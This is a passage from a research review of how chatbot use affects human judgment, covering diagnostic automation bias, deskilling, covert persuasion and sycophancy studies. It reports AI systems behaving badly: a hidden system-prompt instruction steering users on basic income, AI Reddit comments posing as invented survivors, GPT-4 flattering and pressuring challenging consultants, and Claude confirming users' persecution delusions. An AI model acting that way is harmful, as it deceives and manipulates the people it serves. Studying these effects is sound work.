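*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations.

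Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which doctors had received flawed advice. Doctors with sound advice averaged 85%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a likely range of about 8 to 20. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90% of cases with sound advice and 76% with flawed advice. If all of the 14-point difference came from the three cases where the advice contained errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

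The trial shows that training and medical knowledge don't reliably protect doctors from a model's mistakes. Because no group worked without the model, the trial couldn't measure how much harm the wrong advice did compared with no advice. It also didn't test whether fluency misled the doctors, as NEJM Clinician's term "fluency trap" implies, because they never saw the same errors in worse prose. They may instead have expected GPT-4o to be right, as it often is on written cases. The limit of 12.5 minutes per case may also have discouraged them from checking.

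Doctors seeing a real patient have more to check advice against. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some specialists had a chatbot's assessment when they saw a patient. An analysis could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of specialists without the chatbot, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The paper calls this compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote, which is too strong because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway.

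### Saying "I don't know"

People who doubt an AI answer can accept it, look for a better one, or decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on this choice with 3,132 people. Quattrociocchi is the computer scientist who proposed the idea of epistemia.

Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in "Asterix and Obelix". The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get them wrong. They counted blank and nonsense responses as "I don't know". In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with prerecorded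 wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as strong in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, so it didn't depend on people choosing to consult the AI.

In the second experiment, participants also rated their confidence, and some had money at stake. Among those with no money at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 and reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. Those with money at stake gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only if they were more than 50% likely to be right. Participants in this group who had the AI declined only 2% of the questions and got 17% right, which works out to an average loss of about 38 cents over the six questions. Those without it declined 21%, got 33% right and lost about 8 cents.

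Marcoccia and colleagues expected AI to weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline to answer, but they found no sign of this in three experiments. When money was at stake, people with access to AI asked it for advice less often and gave more correct answers. They also declined more often in the later experiments, which reminded them of the payments at every question, but always far less often than people without AI. People therefore kept some ability to resist the AI's advice, and they resisted it more when mistakes cost them money.

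Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But whether it is sensible to trust advice depends on what people can know at the time, and participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. When the researchers also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to models like these could reasonably expect a correct answer, and the researchers didn't name the model used in the experiment.

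Stronger evidence is that access to the AI reduced the number of correct answers, so people must have given up some answers they would otherwise have got right. Marcoccia and colleagues contrast this with people's usual reluctance to move towards someone else's estimate, which Mercier also cites. However, people without AI had little confidence in their answers, and many of their correct ones were probably guesses. A person who is 30% sure that a uniform was red should switch if a source she believes to be right 80% of the time gives another colour. Her mistake would be to overrate the source on this kind of question, and participants got no feedback from which they could learn that.

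Some participants may also have wanted to finish quickly for a base payment of 30 pence. The easiest option without AI is to leave a blank, which counts as "I don't know", but with AI, copying the answer is almost as easy and counts as a response. This could explain some of the drop, though probably less of it when people stood to lose money.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people answered because they trusted the AI, because having an answer made it easier to commit to one, or because fluent wording kept them from pausing to doubt. They also didn't test a model that is usually right. With such a model, answering more questions would mostly be an improvement.

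## Surveys and learning studies of thinking skills

Experiments on AI advice test how people respond to a given answer. A separate worry is that relying on AI every day makes people worse at checking answers, so that they miss errors even when they are trying to find them. Accepting one wrong answer doesn't show that someone has lost this skill, and people can lose it through lack of practice even if their chatbot is always right.

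Lisanne Bainbridge argued in a 1983 paper on automation that if a machine handles the routine cases and leaves only the exceptions to a person, that person gets little practice and is badly prepared when an exception comes. Her argument doesn't depend on how the machine words its output, or on whether it uses words.

People may perform poorly without AI because they have lost a skill, never learned it, or still have it but don't use it. For example, a student who let a chatbot do the exercises may never have learned the method, and a worker may know how to check a report but no longer bother.

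### Surveys of AI users

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the UK and reported that those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. These scores measure how critically people believe they think, because all eight critical-thinking questions in the published questionnaire are self-ratings, for example of how often people compare information from multiple sources. Gerlich says the questionnaire drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, but that test has problems to solve.

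The question about how often people used AI gave virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone used chatbots. The questions about cognitive offloading were mostly about search engines, smartphones and other digital devices. The paper also reports the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another.

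Part of the correlation between AI use and critical-thinking scores may come from the questions themselves. Four of the eight critical-thinking questions ask how people treat information from AI, such as whether they question its assumptions. Someone who distrusts AI will probably score high on these and also use AI less, even if using AI has no effect on thinking.

The cause could also run the other way, with people who dislike effortful thinking turning to AI more often. Shaw and Nave's first experiment fits this, since people who enjoyed effortful thinking consulted the AI less. Education could also contribute, because more educated people in Gerlich's sample used AI less (a correlation of −0.34) and rated their critical thinking higher (0.34). Using the lower figure for the main correlation, we can estimate what remains among people with the same education:

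(−0.49 + 0.34 × 0.34) / (1 − 0.34²) = −0.42.

Education therefore explains only a little of the correlation. The calculation can't rule out reverse causation, because the survey questioned everyone only once. Gerlich also reports that offloading accounts for more than half of the link between AI use and critical thinking, but that analysis assumes AI use comes first.

Gerlich interviewed 50 of the participants, and some said they felt they were losing the ability to think critically. They may be right, but people are unreliable judges of such changes in themselves. Many people who listened to self-help tapes in Greenwald's study believed they had improved when they had not.

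In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked about specific tasks instead of general habits, and collected 936 examples of AI use. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically and rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task and in their own.

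Participants reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI roughly halved the odds that they reported it. For someone who would otherwise report it in 60% of tasks (odds of 1.5), one more point would lower that to about 43% (odds of 0.75). Each extra point of confidence in themselves raised the odds by about 30%.

People's general trust in AI made no detectable difference once the researchers had accounted for these ratings. How good they thought the AI was at the specific task did matter, as we would expect if they were deferring sensibly. Some of their explanations fit this, such as that the task was trivial or that the AI had done well on similar tasks before. Others were more worrying, such as lacking the time or the knowledge to check. One sales representative with a daily quota to meet said there was little room to ponder the results.

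Self-reports like these can show when people think they are checking and why they sometimes don't, but not whether the checking works. A worker who reads a draft carefully but misses an error will report critical thinking, while an expert who sees at a glance that the draft is fine may report none. Self-reports are also a poor way to detect an effect of fluency, because readers would not know that good prose had made them less critical.

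In most of the examples, participants said that activities such as analysing and evaluating took less effort with AI. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some participants confused less effort on these activities with an easier task overall. The AI could also have helped them do the same amount of thinking with less effort. Many participants described new work, such as checking the AI's claims against other sources, so some of their effort had moved from finding information to verifying it.

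Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned people to write an argument with or without ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group reported less mental effort and attention. Because assignment was random, ChatGPT probably caused the difference, but people use such tools partly to save effort. Participants answered the questionnaire right after writing, so it can't show whether they would put in less effort next time.

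### Essays and brain activity

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded people's brain activity as well as their own reports. They divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with GPT-4o, another with a search engine and the third with no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each. The researchers recorded electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and used it to estimate how strongly activity at one site influenced activity at another. They report that this influence, which they call connectivity, was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the group with GPT-4o.

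After the first session, 15 of the 18 GPT-4o users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just handed in, and none quoted it correctly. By the third session, six still couldn't quote correctly. This may be because people remember their own sentences better than ones they have pasted in. The results show that these users hadn't absorbed the text, but not that they had become less able to write or judge an essay.

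The fourth session is more relevant to lasting change. Eighteen participants returned, and those who had used GPT-4o now wrote without it on a topic they had already covered. Their connectivity was higher than the no-tools group's in its first session, but lower than in its second and third. Kosmyna and colleagues interpret this as a sign of "cognitive debt", in which saving effort now weakens independent thinking later.

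Lack of practice would produce the same pattern. The former GPT-4o users were writing their first unaided essay of the study, so it is unsurprising that they resembled neither complete beginners nor people on their third attempt. Human teachers also gave their essays high marks. Although the study lasted four months, these users had each spent only about an hour writing with GPT-4o, which is very little time to lose a skill.

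Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) raise further problems in their comment on the preprint. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The preprint describes running up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without explaining how the researchers chose them or making clear how they corrected for running so many. It also gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

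Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less thinking, since it could also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. They also point out that search engine users quoted their essays about as well as people with no tools, even though cognitive debt should grow with any reliance on outside help. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna herself warns against overinterpreting the study, which can't show whether habitual use changes how people think.

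### Taking the tool away

The clearest way to find out whether AI affects what people can do alone is to give it to some of them at random, take it away, and then test everyone. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind in mathematics lessons. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a large Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*.

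KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* describes a study of three groups of students. One group practised with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a tutor version that gave hints but not answers, and the third had no AI. Students with the ordinary version solved 48% more practice problems than the third group, but scored 17% lower on a later test taken without AI. These percentages are relative, so a 17% drop would lower a score of 30 out of 100 to about 25. Students with the tutor version solved 127% more practice problems than the third group and did about as well on the test.

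The difference between the two versions of the chatbot suggests that fluency did not cause the harm to learning. Both presumably wrote equally smooth prose, but students learned less only with the version that would do the problems for them, most likely because they missed out on practice. They failed to learn some mathematics rather than losing what they already knew.

Adults who already have a skill can also do worse after using AI, at least briefly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5, which had the answers in advance. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped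 11%.

Much of that gap may be an artefact of who was excluded. The analysis left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. It therefore excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which probably removed more weak participants from the group without AI.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. Among the 585 people who remained, those who had been given the AI solved 71% of the final problems, while the others solved 77%. This time, the difference in how many problems they skipped was small enough to be due to chance. So the AI made people worse at the final problems, but probably by about six percentage points, not 17.

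Most people with the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about as many as those without AI. The two groups of AI users had done about equally well on the first test, but they chose how to use the AI, so they may have differed in ways the test missed. Motivation could also explain part of the overall effect. Participants got the same pay however many problems they solved, and those who had just lost an easy source of answers may have seen little reason to try.

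Other recent results are similar. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people scored higher on logic puzzles while using AI than they later did alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised programming study by Shen and Tamkin in which people with access to AI mastered an unfamiliar code library less well. The paper warns that results like these don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

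Longer studies are more relevant to whether AI's effects on thinking last. Liu and colleagues cite Barcaui's finding that undergraduates' performance remained lower after AI-assisted coursework. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* mentions a study lasting several weeks in which AI improved people's accuracy while they used it. Over those weeks, their accuracy before receiving help in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items just after using AI declined.

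*PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem AI could do for them, and later did worse on supervised retention tests. Because the students were not randomly assigned to use AI, other changes over those years may have contributed.

AI can also help people reason, though it is less clear that the benefit lasts once the help is removed. Lee and colleagues cite early studies in which AI feedback improved the quality and logical structure of people's writing, especially among weaker students. This would be a gain in skill only if the improvement also appeared in work they did without the feedback. It may not carry over, as with the mathematics tutor, which more than doubled students' practice scores but gave them no advantage on the test.

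### Doctors without their usual aid

Experienced professionals provide a better test of whether people lose skills they already have. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They compared colonoscopies that the doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres began routinely using AI to detect polyps in late 2021 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*).

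Before the change, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the figure then fell to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points with a likely range of 1.6 to 10.5. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Fluency can't explain this result, because the AI analyses images and writes no prose. Romańczyk speculated in Fortune (2025) that the doctors had come to rely on the AI too much. They may have grown used to waiting for it to flag things, like Skitka's students, who missed events that their automated aid didn't flag. In that case, they might still have the skill but search less carefully.

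It is also uncertain whether AI caused the drop. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or centres to use AI, and the patients, staff or workload could have changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions that other factors may have influenced the findings. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study, concludes instead that doctors learned from using AI over the long term.

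### Ranking the designs

The table ranks these designs from strongest to weakest by what they can establish about lasting change.

| Design | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with a delayed test without AI | None described above in enough detail to judge | AI caused a change that lasted at least until the test |
| Randomised trial with a test soon after AI use | Bastani and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | AI caused a change, which may or may not last |
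| Comparison of performance before and after AI arrived | Budzyń and colleagues | Performance changed over a longer period, possibly for other reasons |
| Small laboratory study over several sessions | Kosmyna and colleagues | A possible effect for larger studies to test |
| Survey at a single time | Gerlich; Lee and colleagues | Which people report less critical thinking, but not whether they have changed |

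The order of the second and third designs is debatable. A short trial identifies the cause but may measure only a passing loss of motivation, while a before-and-after comparison covers months of real work but can't isolate the cause. Each makes up for the other's main weakness, so similar results from both on the same skill would be fairly convincing. So far, researchers have used them to test different skills, such as school mathematics and finding adenomas.

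Neither skill is the same as scrutinising a written claim. To test whether chatbot use weakens that scrutiny, researchers could randomly assign people to use a chatbot regularly or go without one for several months. Some weeks after the chatbot users had stopped, everyone would judge a mixture of sound and faulty arguments without help. If regular use weakens scrutiny, the former chatbot users should be worse at telling the two apart. A third group using an equally accurate but clumsily worded chatbot would show whether fluency contributed to the effect.

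## Influence in ordinary use

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a topic chosen by the researchers. Outside the laboratory, people open a chatbot for their own reasons, and a company that wanted to change their views would have to do it while helping them with something else. An early example came in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives with every conversation. A small change to those instructions can evidently alter what a chatbot tells many people. But users noticed this change almost at once, and nobody appears to have measured whether it changed anyone's mind.

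### A hidden instruction

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment on a subtler attempt. The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could choose between DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and could import their preferences from a chatbot they already used. They had about four weeks to get used to the platform, during which their trust in it rose slightly.

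The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a confidential instruction about universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The instruction was to add a sentence or two against the participant's view of the policy when a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and at the end one of them, with 632 people, also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

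Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up naturally in talk about work and money. Even so, the hidden instruction moved attitudes only 0.034 SD towards the model's side, while the open conversation moved them 0.36 SD. In a vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden instruction's effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.07 SD, and none of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected it.

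One reason is that many people never saw the message. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story and some suggested economic topics to the platform for all three groups. By the end, the model had mentioned the policy to 60% of the covert group, but in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

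Some of those mentions were too hedged to count as arguments. The instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the model's assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, the effect on the people it reached was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

That is about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the rarity of the messages explains only part of the gap.

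More exposure didn't visibly help either. The researchers replayed each participant's earlier conversations to predict how often the hidden instruction would come into play. People in the top third on this measure went on to have an average of 1.87 conversations in which the model argued its side, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions shifted no further. However, this was a weak test. The covert group averaged about 1.2 such conversations per person, so if the effect grew in proportion to their number, the difference between the top and bottom thirds would have been only about

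(0.034 / 1.2) × (1.87 − 0.78) ≈ 0.03 SD,

which the study could easily have missed.

The comparison also favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert messages were weeks old. In the British persuasion experiments, roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would fall to about 0.14 SD, which is four times the covert effect rather than ten. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later that would have measured any fading, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

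The researchers did find signs that the effect faded in the covert group. It was 0.10 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey. This result is only suggestive, because these people used the chatbot differently from the rest and the researchers had not planned the analysis.

### Fluent, brief and rare

The covert messages had a weak effect even though they appeared inside helpful answers, on a familiar platform, with no obvious attempt to persuade. These are close to the conditions under which Maynard expects people to check least, so the result counts against the idea that fluent prose slips past people's judgment. Poor writing can't explain the weak effect, because in a separate test the same two models shifted opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD when they could argue for a whole conversation.

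The covert messages contained much less argument. Sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. But word count may not fully explain the difference in effect. People who encountered the covert arguments did so in about 2.7 conversations on average, or roughly 150 words in total. That is about 70% of the amount in the open conversation, yet the effect was only a fifth as large. The open conversation probably also contained arguments in sentences that didn't name the policy, and it allowed the model to answer objections. The effect of a passing remark may also fade before the next one.

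Hiding a message's purpose seems to matter less than many people fear. Participants were far more likely to say that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them than to say this of a chatbot that discussed autumn (a difference of 1.55 SD), yet the open chatbot was the one that changed their minds. If people resist persuasion mainly by spotting it, the covert version should have been more persuasive than the open one.

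Some people in the covert group also seem to have noticed the persuasion, even though it amounted to only a sentence or two every few weeks. Compared with people who used the ordinary chatbot, the covert group was 0.13 SD more likely to say that the platform was trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more likely to call it biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences are small, equivalent to about one person in eight moving one point on a five-point scale, and the group sent about as many messages and trusted the platform about as much as the others. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would face a trade-off, since more forceful persuasion would work better but drive more users away.

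Covert bias worked better when people were already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. One version had a hidden instruction to argue that social media benefits mental health and not to volunteer any harms, which is the selective use of facts that Jones and Bergen describe. The other version gave a balanced account. The biased version made attitudes 0.17 SD more favourable to social media. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and no longer detectable after nine. The result suggests that a chatbot's hidden bias influences users most on questions they bring to it.

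The experiment differed from ordinary use in some ways. Participants were paid for every week they had at least ten conversations, and they knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive information. A determined company could also train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it to. On the other hand, most political issues give a model fewer chances to raise them than basic income does, and people have firmer opinions about them.

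### How often people bring up politics

The best public figures on political use come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analyses 250,000 conversations from one week in September. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. In a sample of that size, 0.01% is about 25 conversations. Velez and colleagues similarly found that about 0.7% of conversations on their own platform during the experiment concerned the midterm elections.

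*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at only about half a percent of US conversations, next to home furnishing in its ranking of topics. This is probably lower than 5.75% because the paper defines politics more narrowly. It also reports that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The political share rose by about 20% in states holding primary elections in May, which is only about 0.1 percentage points on a base of half a percent.

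According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. But they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests.

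Those are the contests voters know least about, and in the quiz and persuasion experiments, people who knew less were easier to influence. A model's slant could therefore matter more in a race for county judge than in one for the Senate, even if few people ask about either. The shares are also percentages of conversations, not people. If someone has 200 conversations a month and asks about the election in one of them, that is only 0.5% of their conversations, but that one may affect their vote.

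### Why the effects are hard to see

Several writers have asked why persuasion on the scale seen in experiments has not shown up in public life. Simon thinks persuading people is the "easy" part and getting their attention is harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching them, costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaigning. A model can produce arguments for almost nothing, but campaigns still have to pay to reach voters, which is presumably why the savings aren't larger.

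Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar argument. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use models that out-argue champion debaters, so if this ability carried over outside the lab, we should see its effects. Tadepalli finds no evidence of them and concludes that models "can't make you listen". Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that models probably don't yet out-persuade professionals in the real world. But Linch counts much more as persuasion, including building relationships, capturing attention and changing what people think everyone else believes, and a paid 14-minute chat tests few of these skills.

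Tadepalli is right that laboratory results don't automatically carry over to ordinary use, and the field experiment supports this. But when an effect may be small, failing to see it is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Even with 2,566 people and a randomised comparison group, Velez and colleagues only just detected a shift of 0.034 SD. Someone watching an election could not distinguish a shift that small from everything else that moves votes.

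Small shifts can still matter when they reach many people, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate a shift of 1 percentage point on a ballot measure. If every voter used the chatbot, the margin would change by two points, because each voter who switches adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other. If a quarter of voters used it, the margin would change by half a point, enough to decide only a very close contest. The estimate is also uncertain, ranging from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and voters would probably move less on a candidate they already know than on basic income.

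The argument about attention applies better to campaigns that have to find their audience than to companies that run chatbots, whose users arrive with a question and read the answer. A chatbot company's influence is limited instead by how often users ask about a topic it wants to influence them on.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of attention by studying people who had asked for arguments. Between late 2024 and early 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers did not tell the forum's members and told the moderators only afterwards. The moderators made the experiment public in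 April 2025. After widespread criticism and a threat of legal action from Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

Members of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to a draft of the paper, the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. The difference is large and comes from a real setting, but the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to receive an AI or a human comment. The human comments include quick remarks by people who were hardly trying and replies to posts that the researchers might not have chosen. People may also award a delta as a public courtesy, and nobody checked whether those who gave one still held the new view a week later.

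The invented identities make it hard to attribute the comments' persuasiveness to the writing. Readers have good reason to take an argument about sexual violence seriously when it comes from someone who claims to be a survivor, because a survivor would know things that others don't. Even careful readers would have been deceived about the source, since nothing in a comment could show that its author didn't exist. Judging by this experiment, false testimony is at least as serious a worry as fluent prose.

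### Consultants who pushed back

In another study, professionals did question what a model told them. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes how Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check the model's output, for instance by asking it to justify a figure or pointing out an inconsistency. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that the study had 244 consultants, so the 72 are probably the ones who challenged the model.

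When consultants pushed back, GPT-4 usually defended its recommendation instead of reconsidering it. It first added more supporting statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, praised them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its partnership with the user. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". One of them, Kate Kellogg of MIT, argues that having a human check a model is not a reliable safeguard if the checking prompts more persuasion.

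Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, objects that the study used OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, which was already old, and that the task may not have had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might defend a recommendation in the same way. The objection about the task is more serious, because we can't tell whether the model should have backed down without knowing whether it was wrong. A consultant who asks for a justification is also asking for more reasons, so a reply full of statistics may just be what they requested.

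The study is still a useful counterpart to research on sycophancy. Claude apologised and abandoned its correct answer about the circles when Mishra questioned it, while GPT-4 defended its position to the consultants while flattering them. Both replies are troubling because the user can't tell from either one whether the first answer was right. Walsh reasonably recommends checking facts outside the chat.

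The study is some evidence against the claim that fluent prose stops people thinking, since these consultants had read a fluent answer and were questioning it. The account of the model's tactics doesn't show whether those tactics then wore the consultants down. To find out, the researchers would need to compare how often consultants accepted a wrong recommendation with and without the extra rhetoric.

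### Conversations that may distort beliefs

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of ordinary use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used other Claude models to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. Among other things, they checked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, and for users who handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model.

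About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe reality distortion potential. In these, Claude confirmed a delusion or gave the user invented information. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use.

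The most common way Claude might have distorted users' beliefs was by agreeing with them. In one group of conversations, users said they were being followed or persecuted, and Claude treated everyday events as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The next most common was false precision, for instance about how someone else felt or what would happen. Claude invented facts less often. Users typically sought out the distortion and built on it, and the conversations tended to escalate.

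This looks more like the experiments on personal conflicts, in which responses that supported people's side swayed them, than like fluent prose making readers less critical. The users were asking for such responses, and capital letters and emphatic agreement are not especially polished writing.

The classifications are rough. In more than 95% of test cases, the model's rating was within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level whenever the human chose none, mild or moderate. The rates for the rare, severe cases are therefore best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

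Sharma and colleagues say that they mainly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the user believes or goes on to do. They found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had taken on a distorted belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurs in the summaries. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people may never return to tell the chatbot what happened.

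The rates could also overstate Claude's effect. Someone who believes the neighbours are spying on him may have believed it for years, and might have acted on it after talking to a friend, reading a forum or brooding. Without a comparison group of similar people who didn't use the chatbot, or who used one that disagreed with them, observation can't show how many of these beliefs would have existed anyway. It also can't show how many people Claude talked out of a false belief, because the study was designed to detect harm.

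The same problem affects two of the study's other findings. Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the kind of people who leave ratings and what they were willing to tell a chatbot may also have changed. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with this potential for harm than to others. They may have liked being agreed with, or they may have been pleased to get help with something that mattered to them, which is also when a chatbot has the most opportunity to mislead.

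## Warnings, labels and other attempts to increase scrutiny

Experiments that add a warning or redesign the interface can help test whether people who accept a chatbot's answer could have checked it, which records of ordinary use can't show. If a few sentences of warning make people resist an argument they would otherwise have accepted, the argument's fluency had not made them unable to scrutinize it.

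### Better judgment or less trust

A warning can reduce overreliance without improving people's judgment, because people who trust a model less may reject more of its right answers as well as its wrong ones. The invented figures below illustrate this for yes-or-no questions, where rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one.

| Readers | Accept right answers | Accept wrong answers | Gap (points) | Score if the AI is right 90% of the time | Score if the AI is right 50% of the time |
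|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 60% | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| Warning that only lowers trust | 60% | 40% | 20 | 60% | 60% |
| Warning that improves judgment | 80% | 40% | 40 | 78% | 70% |

Both warnings reduce acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points, so they would look equally effective in a study that measured only overreliance. But general distrust lowers readers' scores by 16 points when the AI is right 90% of the time, and does not lower them when it is right half the time, as in several of the experiments on AI advice.

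### Warnings about a model's motives

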